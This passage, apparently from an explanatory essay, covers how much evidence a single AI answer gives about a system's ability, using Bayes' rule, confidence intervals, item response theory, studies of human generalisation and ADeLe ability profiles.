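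Lewis and Mitchell also tested models and people on puzzles with a grid of digits and one blank cell to fill in. When the blank could be anywhere instead of always in the bottom right corner, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0 to 47.7 per cent, while people's rose from 71.5 to 77.1 per cent. GPT-4 located the blank in a simple grid nine times out of nine, which makes it much less plausible that its score fell because it couldn't tell where the blank was. That explanation is still plausible for GPT-3.5, whose score fell just as far, because it located the blank only six times out of nine. The results also limit the counting explanation, since moving the blank doesn't scramble an alphabet.

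A test that removes an obstacle must not also teach the model the ability being tested. Lampinen's worked examples may have shown the models which task they were doing or taught them how to do it. Reynolds and McDonell argued that examples often help a model find a task it has already learned. A tester can try to tell these apart by using examples that show the task's format but not its rule. If those help as much as full examples, the model had probably already learned the rule.

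A remedy for wrong answers should also be tested on questions the model used to get right. GPT-3 was notorious for earnestly answering nonsensical questions, and its defenders showed that it would stop if the prompt invited it to reply "Yo be real" to nonsense. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tried a similar prompt, with "I don't know" as a further option, on a wider range of questions. GPT-3 sometimes replied "Yo be real" to questions that made sense, and it said "I don't know" to many easy ones. If GPT-3 could already recognise nonsense and had only needed a prompt that allowed it to say so, it should have kept answering the sensible questions.

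## Calculating how much one answer should change a belief

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a system can do a task, asks it one question and gets a correct answer. To calculate how much more confident they should now be, they need Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a competent system would give that answer divided by the probability that an incompetent one would.

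The rule is simplest in terms of *odds*. A hypothesis with a probability of 0.75 is three times as likely to be true as false, so its odds are 3 to 1. To turn odds of *o* to 1 back into a probability, divide *o* by *o* + 1. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence affects the odds only through the likelihood ratio, and everything else the judge believes goes into the starting odds. When the chatbot named the hidden playing card, the ratio in favour of telepathy was 52, but someone who had given telepathy one chance in a million should now give it only about one in 19,000.

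### A right answer and a wrong one

Suppose a judge starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that a system is competent, and asks it a question with two possible answers. A competent system gets such questions right 90 per cent of the time, and an incompetent one gets half of them right by guessing. The likelihood ratio of a correct answer is 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8. A correct answer therefore raises the odds to 1.8 to 1, and the judge's belief that the system is competent rises from 0.5 to about 0.64.

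An open question is a much better test. If a guess succeeds only 1 time in 100, the ratio is 90 and belief rises to 0.99. But suppose the question is old, and there is about a 29 per cent chance that an incompetent system has memorised the answer. That system's chance of being right is then about 0.3, so the ratio falls to 3 and the same response should raise the judge's belief only to 0.75.

For a wrong answer, the judge compares a competent system's chance of being wrong with an incompetent one's. On the two-option question these are 0.1 and 0.5, so the ratio is 0.2 and belief falls to 0.17. On the open question they are 0.1 and 0.99, and belief falls to 0.09. Suppose an auxiliary factor, such as a hidden instruction, has a 40 per cent chance of making any system fail. On the open question, a competent system is then wrong 46 per cent of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) and an incompetent one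 99.4 per cent of the time, so belief falls only to 0.32.

| Question | Right if competent | Right if not | Belief after a right answer | Belief after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Open | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Open, with possible recall | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Open, with a possible auxiliary factor | 0.54 | 0.006 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

If a system might have recalled the answer, a correct answer is much weaker evidence, but the evidence from a wrong answer hardly changes. An auxiliary factor instead weakens the evidence from a wrong answer. It cuts both systems' chances of success by the same proportion, so the likelihood ratio for a correct answer is still 90. Judges should therefore look for recall and shortcuts when the answer is correct, and for obstacles when it is wrong.

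The table also shows that success is not always stronger evidence than failure. It is stronger on the open question, especially when there is a possible obstacle. On the two-option question, a wrong answer is stronger evidence because it favours incompetence by 5 to 1, while a right answer favours competence by only 1.8 to 1.

Doctors use likelihood ratios to interpret medical tests, and *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* gives a rough scale for them. A positive result with a ratio above 10 is strong evidence of disease, 5 to 10 is moderate, 2 to 5 is weak, and below 2 is very weak. The article's example has a ratio of 3.85, which it describes as too low for a diagnosis without other evidence. On this scale, a correct answer that the AI system might have recalled is weak evidence, and a correct answer to a yes-or-no question is very weak evidence.

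### One answer as one draw

So far "competent" has meant being right 90 per cent of the time. A judge who does not want to assume that figure can ask which success rates are compatible with the answer. Statisticians usually express this as a 95 per cent *confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that includes the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time. The exact version, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, leaves out a rate only if it would produce a result at least this good, or at least this bad, less than 2.5 per cent of the time.

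After one success in one trial, the exact 95% interval for the system's success rate runs from 0.025 to 1. A system that succeeds one time in forty could have produced that success, and so could one that never fails. After one failure, the interval runs from 0 to 0.975.

The formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval in most textbooks doesn't work for a single answer. It takes the observed success rate *p* in *N* trials and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). When every answer is right, *p* is 1 and the standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a point and one correct answer appears to show that the system is always right. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the formula for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated evaluations whose true success rates they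 knew. Even with 100 questions, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too cautious and recommend two narrower ones. For one success in one trial, Wilson's interval runs from 0.21 to 1. If all success rates are treated as equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian interval runs from 0.16 to 0.99. Both are too wide to help a judge tell a reliable system from one that usually fails.

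More attempts narrow the range considerably. The table gives exact intervals for a system's success rate on one prompt.

| Attempts | All correct | 80 per cent correct | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 to 1 | – | 0 to 0.975 |
| 5 | 0.48 to 1 | 0.28 to 0.99 | 0 to 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.83 to 1 | 0.56 to 0.94 | 0 to 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.96 to 1 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0 to 0.04 |

Five correct answers in a row make it unlikely that the system usually gets this prompt wrong, and twenty are enough to call it fairly reliable on this prompt. For GPT-5.2 in the asthma experiment, the interval for the rate of correct answers is 0.05 to 0.36 when it had to choose a letter and 0.86 to 1 when it answered in its own words. These intervals are far apart, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference, but both are based on only one patient's case.

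The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they are not at a temperature of zero.

### What repetition cannot measure

A judge who repeats one prompt learns how consistent the system is on that prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, the variation between answers to the same question, from data noise, the variation that comes from which questions were chosen. Averaging over repeated answers reduces prediction noise but cannot reduce or even reveal data noise. This doesn't matter if nobody cares about any other question, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test with published questions, but someone who types a sum into a chatbot usually cares whether it can do other sums too.

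Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both kinds of variation for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs of each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7 per cent of the problems. They write the variance of an average score, a measure of how far it would move if somebody repeated the whole test with new problems, as

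variance = (B + W/R) / N

*N* is the number of problems and *R* is the number of runs per problem. *B* is the variance in the model's success rate from one problem to the next, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same problem. Adding problems reduces the uncertainty from both *B* and *W*, while adding runs per problem reduces only the uncertainty from *W*.

For the median model, *W* was about a third of *B*. With *N* = 1 and *R* = 100, the formula implies that a hundred runs of one problem are about as informative as single runs of 1.3 different problems. On the full set of 99 problems, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14 per cent, and no model's by more than 23 per cent. Treating all the runs as independent produces intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems.

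Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature, and a given model tended to solve each of their problems either always or never. Repeating a prompt is more useful when answers vary more. On creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes between 10.6 and 33.7 per cent of the total variance to a model responding differently to the same prompt. This variation differed by model, so a single sample might be enough to rank Gemini 3 Pro roughly but could easily misrank Grok 4.1.

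Repetition is also more useful for comparing two models than for judging one. When both answer the same questions, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, because similar models tend to struggle with the same questions. Wang found that in such comparisons prediction noise was typically larger than the remaining variation from question difficulty.

Tasks with similar average scores can differ in how much a model's results vary between questions and between repeated attempts at the same question. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from NIST, the US standards institute, includes two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83 per cent. One consisted of word problems about small tables of penguins, and the other asked whether arguments were logically valid. On the penguin task, the models were more consistent when asked the same question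 again, but their success varied more from one question to another. Compared with one answer on the logic task, one answer on the penguin task is therefore better evidence of how a model will do on the same question again, but weaker evidence of how it will do on the task's other questions.

A judge should still rerun a prompt that gives a surprising result. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) put each of its data-science prompts to models about 100 times and found patterns of instability that a single run would have missed. But a consistent result is not necessarily correct. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested models on a method of managing software projects, and no model's score moved by more than 1.6 percentage points over five runs. The paper warns that a model this stable may still get particular questions wrong every time, for example by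 misreading restrictive wording.

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the results are independent given each hypothesis, which is much closer to true for two new questions than for one question asked twice. In the earlier example of an open question whose answer an incompetent system might have memorised, one correct answer gave a ratio of 3 and a belief of 0.75. Suppose the judge asks the same question again and gets another correct answer. A competent system that is right 90 per cent of the time has a 0.81 chance of answering correctly twice. An incompetent system's chance is still about 0.29, because a system that memorised the answer will be right both times. The combined ratio is therefore 2.8, and the belief falls to 0.73. Multiplying 3 by 3 would have wrongly raised it to 0.9.

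### Answers that somebody chose to show

All of this assumes that the judge would have seen the answer whether it was right or wrong, but people on social media mostly post the answers that impress or amuse them. Suppose a system succeeds at some task 5 per cent of the time. The chance that it fails twenty times in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so someone who tries twenty times has about a 0.64 chance of getting at least one success to post. With a hundred tries, the chance is over 0.99.

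A judge starts with even odds between this system and one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If the judge asks once and sees a success, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18, and their belief in the better system should rise to 0.95. If the judge instead sees a success that someone picked from twenty attempts, the ratio is only about 1 ÷ 0.64, because the better system was almost certain to succeed at least once, and their belief should rise only to 0.61. If the person who posted the success adds that the other nineteen attempts failed, the twenty results together are overwhelming evidence against the better system.

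Usually nobody says how many attempts there were. A judge who thinks one attempt and twenty attempts are equally likely can average the two cases, which gives a ratio of about 2.7 and a belief of 0.73. The exact figure deserves little weight, but it is far below 0.95.

Collections of chatbot blunders have the same weakness. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time has an 88 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in twenty attempts, so a determined critic will nearly always find one.

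Companies can also report results selectively. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites a finding by Singh and colleagues that selective reporting of commercial models' results had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard. Selection is harmless only when the system under test does the selecting. If a product makes twenty attempts at every question and reliably picks the right one itself, its users benefit each time.

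### Easy questions and hard ones

A correct answer to a hard question intuitively counts for more than a correct answer to an easy one. *Item response theory*, which designers of school and university exams have developed since the 1950s, makes it possible to calculate how much more. An item is a test question. In the simplest version, each test-taker has an ability θ (theta) and each item a difficulty *b*, both on the same scale. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies the formula to language models:

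probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is one half. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.7.

Suppose a judge wants to know whether a system's ability is 0 or 2, and can ask either an easy question of difficulty −2 or a hard one of difficulty 2.

| Result | Probability at ability 0 | Probability at ability 2 | Ratio in favour of ability 2 | Belief in ability 2, from 0.5 |
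|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy item right | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.1 | 0.53 |
| Easy item wrong | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Hard item right | 0.12 | 0.50 | 4.2 | 0.81 |
| Hard item wrong | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.36 |

Success on the hard item and failure on the easy one provide the most information, because one of the two systems would rarely produce those results. Success on the easy item provides almost no information, because both systems would manage it.

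The formula has two common extensions. The first gives each item a *discrimination*, a number that multiplies θ − b and controls how sharply the item separates strong from weak test-takers. Raising it from 1 to 2 increases the ratio for success on the hard item from 4.2 to 28. The second adds a floor for guessing. If the hard item is multiple choice and even the weakest system gets it right a quarter of the time, the ratio for success falls from 4.2 to 1.8. The ratios for failure don't change, because guessing turns the same share of each system's wrong answers into right ones.

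The judge has to know which items are hard for the system. Most people go by what is hard for people, which assumes that items rank in the same order of difficulty for people and machines. But NIST found only a weak relation between the difficulty labels that question writers gave to science questions and how hard those questions were for 22 models. If a question that looks hard to a person has a difficulty of −2 for machines, a correct answer to it has a ratio of 1.1, not the 4.2 the judge would have assumed.

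Researchers can instead estimate difficulty from the answers of many models, but *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that estimates based on tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those based on large samples of people. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), Burden, Voudouris and colleagues object that an item's difficulty and a system's ability are relative to the population tested, so both can change when researchers add newer systems. There may also be no single order of difficulty, because models can differ systematically in which items favour them. To account for this, *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds to the formula a term for how well a particular model and item suit each other.

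### Where the numbers come from

Most of the figures in these examples are invented, and a judge will have to estimate their own. The starting odds can come from a base rate, as when a doctor considers how common a disease is before looking at a test result. For an AI system, a reasonable base rate is the share of comparable current systems that can do the task. This share goes out of date quickly, so a judge whose idea of a typical system is two years old will set the starting odds too low.

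The chance that a system lacking the ability answers correctly is sometimes easy to calculate, as with a multiple-choice question. Otherwise, a tester can estimate it by giving the question to systems known to lack the ability and counting how many get it right.

Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, used the results of 2,765 models on 903 problems from the hardest level of a public mathematics test to estimate how often models solve a problem with and without the skills it requires. They sorted the problems by the skills that each appeared to need. On average, models with all the skills for a problem solved it about half the time, and models that lacked at least one solved it 15 per cent of the time. Taking these averages at face value, a correct answer is a little over three times as likely from a model that has the skills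 as from one that doesn't. It therefore raises a belief of 0.5 that the model has the skills to about 0.77, while a wrong answer lowers it to about 0.37.

These figures justify a smaller change in belief than 0.9 and 0.01 do, but reusing them requires caution. Liu and colleagues inferred the skills partly from the same answers, so "having the skills" is defined by their statistical model. They also left out problems that fewer than 5 per cent of models solved, which probably raised the 15 per cent. Most of the models are well behind current ones. Pure guessing would seldom solve 15 per cent of difficult mathematics problems, so much of that figure presumably comes from partial skill, recall or shortcuts.

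Some inputs need more careful estimates than others. After a correct answer to the open question, lowering the competent system's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.6 still leaves the belief that the system is competent at about 0.98. Raising the incompetent system's chance from 0.01 to 0.1 instead lowers that belief to 0.9. After a wrong answer, the competent system's chance of failure matters most. If it is 0.4 rather than 0.1, the belief ends at 0.29 rather than 0.09.

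When the inputs are vague, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends working with upper and lower bounds. Suppose a judge would accept any starting odds from 3 to 1 against to 3 to 1 in favour, and cannot tell whether the system could have recalled the answer, so the likelihood ratio for a correct answer could be anywhere from 3 to 90. The resulting belief could then be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.996. If the judge writes a new question that rules out recall and narrows the ratio to between 45 and 90, the range shrinks to 0.94 to 0.996 even though the starting odds are as vague as before, so time is better spent improving the question than arguing about the starting odds.

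Bounds of this kind do not account for an explanation that nobody listed, such as the shoe shop's hidden instructions. The calculation divides belief among the hypotheses the judge has thought of, and according to the encyclopedia, including any others can only lower the probability of each listed one.

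## Predicting other tasks from one answer

Few people test an AI system on every task before relying on it, so they guess from the answers they have seen. For example, a user whose chatbot correctly explains a clause in a tenancy agreement may wonder whether to trust it with a tax return. Asking more questions about tenancy agreements would show how reliable the chatbot is on that subject, but whether the results also apply to tax depends on how the system's abilities are related.

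### What people expect after one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make this kind of guess. They call it the *human generalization function* and write it as

b(x | x′, f)

where f is a model, x′ is a question that the person has seen it answer, and x is another question. The value of b is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will get x right. If someone gives a model a 0.6 chance on a physics question, and 0.8 after seeing it solve an equation, the equation has changed their belief by 0.2.

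These beliefs affect how well a model performs in use, because people give it the questions they expect it to get right. Vafa and colleagues write performance in use as

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

where t is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h is the share of the model's work that consists of question x. On an ordinary benchmark, every model gets the same questions. When people choose the questions, h depends on what they believe about the model, so a better model can do worse.

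In their example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user works out that the first model is good only for arithmetic and gives it only arithmetic questions, so the model is always right. The same user decides that the second model is good at mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question. If the three are equally common, the second model is wrong a third of the time, even though it is more capable than the first.

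Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people generalise. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two public collections, and covered subjects including law, chemistry and keeping track of shuffled objects. When the researchers paired questions at random, most answers didn't change participants' estimates, so they trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would, and used more of those pairs in later rounds. The final dataset has 18,972 examples.

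Because of this selection, the full dataset can show when people generalise but not how often. BERT's predictions, which follow a pattern in the data, imply that people are more likely to revise their beliefs after a wrong answer (a probability of 0.46) than after a right one (0.32). A wrong answer in chemistry makes them doubt the model on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom doesn't change what they expect in arithmetic.

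Ignoring the sitcom seems sensible, but people made mistakes on pairs of tasks that looked related. Participants who saw a model work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B got the economics question right and the arithmetic question wrong. It also correctly tracked the positions of three football players through a series of swaps, then failed on a nearly identical problem.

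Vafa and colleagues went on to compare BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the answers of eight models. They scored each estimate as

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α sets how much misplaced trust counts. When α is 1, the score suits a user who would give the model any question it has at least an even chance of getting right. When α is 99, it suits a user who wants to be 99 per cent sure. After rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 had the best score for the first user, 0.569, and the much weaker Alpaca 7B had the worst, 0.466. For the second user the order reversed, with 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for Alpaca. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes are costly, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

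The calculus example shows that this can happen, but the evidence that it did is weak. When α is 99, the score is almost entirely people's doubt, 1 − b, averaged over the questions the model got wrong. The two scores therefore mean that people would have given GPT-4 about a 62 per cent chance of correctly answering the questions it missed, and Alpaca about 61 per cent. GPT-4 still ranked first for a user who wanted to be 90 per cent sure. The scores also cover all the sampled questions, not just those a cautious user would have given to the model. It is safer to conclude that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than those of Alpaca, a far weaker model.

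### Hard for people, hard for machines

One reason people misjudge a model is that they expect it to find the same things difficult as they do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this *human projection*. In their account, the difficulty that someone expects a task to have for an AI system is

λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the system)

where λ is between 0 and 1. Someone whose λ is 1 expects each task to be exactly as difficult for the system as it is for people, though they may still think that the system is more able than people overall.

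They tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from school mathematics tests, and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82 per cent right, compared with 67 per cent for people, but its success did not correlate with how hard people found the problems. It missed about a fifth of both the easy and the hard ones. Participants expected it to do worse on harder problems. On average, they gave it about a 90 per cent chance of answering the easiest problems correctly and 65 per cent for the hardest.

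Participants then saw whether ChatGPT had solved one problem and revised their forecast for another. They raised the forecast more after a success on a problem people found hard, and lowered it more after a failure on one people found easy. This is how a teacher should judge a pupil, and it agrees with item response theory, which uses each item's difficulty for the test-taker. But how hard people found these problems was no substitute for how hard they were for ChatGPT 3.5.

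Seeing more answers did not always correct the mistake. In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between giving a problem to a person and giving it to the AI, and saw after each one whether it had succeeded. The AI was right 66 per cent of the time on both sets of problems, while people were right 78 per cent of the time on the first set and 23 per cent on the second. The best policy was to use the AI only for the second set. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34 per cent of participants ended up giving it both sets, compared with 15 per cent when the experimenters presented it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, but the result suggests that a humanlike manner encourages people to expect humanlike abilities.

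Projection can also make people too pessimistic. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot. Some misread the question as a person might. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is useless but understandable, while advice on baby food is bizarre. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless. After the understandable errors, 49 per cent of participants chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39 per cent after the bizarre ones.

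Dreyfuss and Raux regard the extra loss of trust as a mistake, since most of Dewey's answers were very useful. But the participants had seen only Dewey's errors, and bad chatbots may make bizarre misreadings more often than good ones do. An experiment with a single chatbot can't rule that out.

### Why one answer stands for many in people

Generalising from one answer works fairly well with people because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can do multivariable calculus has almost certainly learned single-variable calculus, and can add. In a smaller survey by Vafa and colleagues on chemistry and logic questions, participants predicted other people's answers better than they predicted language models' answers, though only 15 people supplied the human answers.

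People expect a machine's abilities to go together as a person's do. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after they had seen evidence to the contrary. Exams written for people also rely on abilities being correlated. A bar exam needs to test only a small part of what a lawyer must know, because a candidate who passes has usually learned the rest. It was not designed for AI systems, which may have memorised much of the internet.

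Researchers have looked for bundles in language models using *factor analysis*, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could account for many different scores. According to a 2026 note by the ADeLe Team, a group that develops tests of AI abilities, one such study found three factors, another found one, and a similar analysis by Epoch AI found two. The note attributes the disagreement partly to differences in which models and tests the researchers used. If every model in a study has a particular ability, or none does, that ability can't explain any differences between them, so the analysis misses it.

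Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still be uneven, though the ADeLe Team considers these two beliefs inconsistent. Scores on different tasks can rise together across models while every model remains better at some tasks than at others. Suppose all models are better at law than at counting letters, and each new generation improves at both. A single factor would explain which models score highest. A good answer about law would then be evidence that a model counts better than older models do, but not that it counts well.

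### Strange intelligence and obvious errors

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that people should expect this unevenness. They distinguish "familiar intelligence", which works the way ours does, from "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment, and consider it more general when it covers more kinds of goals and environments. They doubt that a single number can measure it, because the score would depend on how much each task counts, and equally plausible weightings could give very different scores.

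If intelligence were a single quantity, one mistake that no person would make might show that a system was well below human level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that critics make this assumption when they rely on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered to make a system fail. For example, researchers can change an image so slightly that people see no difference, but an image classifier mislabels it. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded in 2015 that such classifiers had not learned the concepts behind the labels, and compared them to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it.

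Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation of Ilyas and colleagues, whose 2019 experiments showed that classifiers respond consistently to image features that people can't see. On this view, the classifier has a reasonable method that differs from ours and therefore fails in different cases. They add that optical illusions fool people too, and nobody takes this as proof that people lack general intelligence. They conclude that an obvious error alone does not show that a system lacks it either.

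Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim is hard to deny given their definition, because failing one task barely narrows a broad range of abilities. But an error can still be evidence, and its strength depends on how someone found it. If narrow systems make obvious errors ten times as often as broadly capable ones, an obvious error on a randomly chosen question favours the narrow system by ten to one. An error that a critic went looking for is much weaker evidence, since anyone who searches long enough will find one in either kind of system. Adversarial testing is such a search, so their claim is strongest for the errors found that way. An error that a user comes across in ordinary work deserves more weight.

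The comparison with illusions has limits too. Someone who suspects that two lines only look unequal can measure them, and illusions rarely interfere with daily life. Illusions show that a generally intelligent system can have blind spots, but not that a particular system's blind spots are as small or as easy to work around as ours. An error is also evidence about the specific ability it involves. If a classifier mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle, its owner should check its labels, even if it is part of a very capable system.

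Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same standard to success, so a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a system has the other abilities of a person with that score.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell puts more weight on the failures. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), she argues that inconsistent and unhumanlike errors are evidence about what is inside these systems. If they have internal models of the world at all, she writes, those models "are not like ours". One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The size doesn't change the total of 190, yet every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way.

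A failure like this makes an earlier success weaker evidence about other tasks. If a model solves the plain problem but not the one with the small kiwis, its method is easier to disrupt than a reader would have guessed from the first answer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could agree with that. Their warning against treating a strange failure as a sign of low intelligence is compatible with Mitchell's warning against treating a success as a sign of humanlike understanding.

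Mitchell also makes the stronger claim that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI. If that were strictly true, no amount of testing on some tasks would help predict how a model would do on others.

### Matching what a task demands with what a model can do

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides evidence that such predictions are possible. Its method, ADeLe, describes tasks and models on the same set of scales.

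"General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power" provides scoring guides for 18 demands that a question can make. Eleven are general abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how long it would take a person. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+", with a description and three sample questions for each level. In one well-known puzzle, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate rating records how hard it would be to guess the answer.

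GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample and agreed on joint ratings. GPT-4o's ratings matched these well, averaging 0.86 on an index where researchers usually regard 0.7 as good agreement.

To measure one of a model's abilities, the researchers take the questions on which no other demand has a higher rating, so that a failure is more likely to be due to the demand they are studying. They calculate the share of correct answers at each level of that demand and fit an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. In the 2025 preprint, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences, so it should get about half of the questions at that level right, more of the easier ones and fewer of the harder ones. The 18 abilities together make up the model's *ability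 profile*.

A profile is more stable than a test score. Llama got 62 per cent of those science questions right, but adding many more level-5 questions would lower its score to below 40 per cent. Its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would not have changed. Adding new models to the study doesn't change a model's ability estimate either, whereas in item response theory it can.

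Profiles also help explain results that seem to conflict, such as when a model appears able to reason on one test but not on another. One small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, scored 90.5 per cent on GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and 13.3 per cent on the hard part of OlymMATH, which contains olympiad problems. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning are between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question demands 2, 1 and 0 on those scales respectively, while a typical hard OlymMATH question demands about 4, and sometimes 5.

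To make more exact forecasts, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each of 15 models, using the ratings of each question and whether the model had answered it correctly. To score a predictor, they paired questions the model got right with questions it got wrong, and calculated how often the predictor gave the correctly answered question a higher chance of success. Guessing would score 0.5. The table, from the preprint, compares this method with two that use the question's text. Its scores give more weight to the stronger models.

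| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Language model trained to predict success | Simple numerical summary of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings have no advantage over the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they carry over better to unfamiliar ones. This is good evidence against the strong version of Mitchell's claim, because results on some tasks helped to predict results on others even though the models' abilities were uneven. On new benchmarks, the predictor still ranked about one pair in four in the wrong order. It also did worse for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 (0.71) than for GPT-4o (0.83).

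Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for general readers, reports that forecasts for models such as GPT-4o were about 88 per cent accurate on new tasks. This figure appears to be the score of 0.88 for forecasts about GPT-4o on new questions from *familiar* tasks. That score measures ranking, not the percentage of forecasts that were correct.

Dreyfuss and Raux, by contrast, found that human difficulty was useless for predicting ChatGPT 3.5's success. The most likely explanation is that their school mathematics problems differ much less from one another than the ADeLe questions, which cover many subjects and run from trivial to very hard. The ADeLe guides also separate demands that a person's overall sense of difficulty combines. Human judgements of difficulty may therefore be a reasonable guide to a model's success when comparing olympiad problems with school sums, but not when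 comparing two school sums.

The published profiles cover models from 2025 or earlier, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful ones have appeared since. The collection also has few questions hard enough to challenge strong models, and only about 300 that test understanding of other minds.

### What one exchange adds to a profile

According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), researchers build a model's profile by running it through enough rated tasks. One exchange provides a single right or wrong answer, which is far too little to determine 18 abilities, or even one. A model with an ability of 4, for example, is as likely to get a level-4 question wrong as right.

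A wrong answer also doesn't show which ability was too low. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a system whose four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question whose demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. Anyone who knows the system's abilities can predict that it will probably fail because its second ability is too low. It is harder to infer the weak ability from a wrong answer. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, demands both reasoning and specialist knowledge, so a wrong answer could be due to a lack of either.

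A judge learns most about an ability from an exchange when the question seriously demands only that ability. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues found that a much smaller set of questions, chosen to avoid repeating the same combinations of demands, gave nearly the same profiles as the full set. A judge who can ask only a few questions should therefore choose ones with different combinations of demands.

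As a rough rule, a success suggests that the system can also answer questions that demand no more on any scale, and a failure suggests that it will also fail questions that demand at least as much on every scale. If a system factors 391, it can probably factor 299, but a thirty-digit number demands far more calculation. The chatbot's correct explanation of the tenancy clause is weak evidence that it knows the tax rules, because tenancy agreements and tax returns both require applied professional knowledge. A tax return also requires calculation, which the question about the clause did not test.

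## Choosing follow-up prompts that separate the explanations

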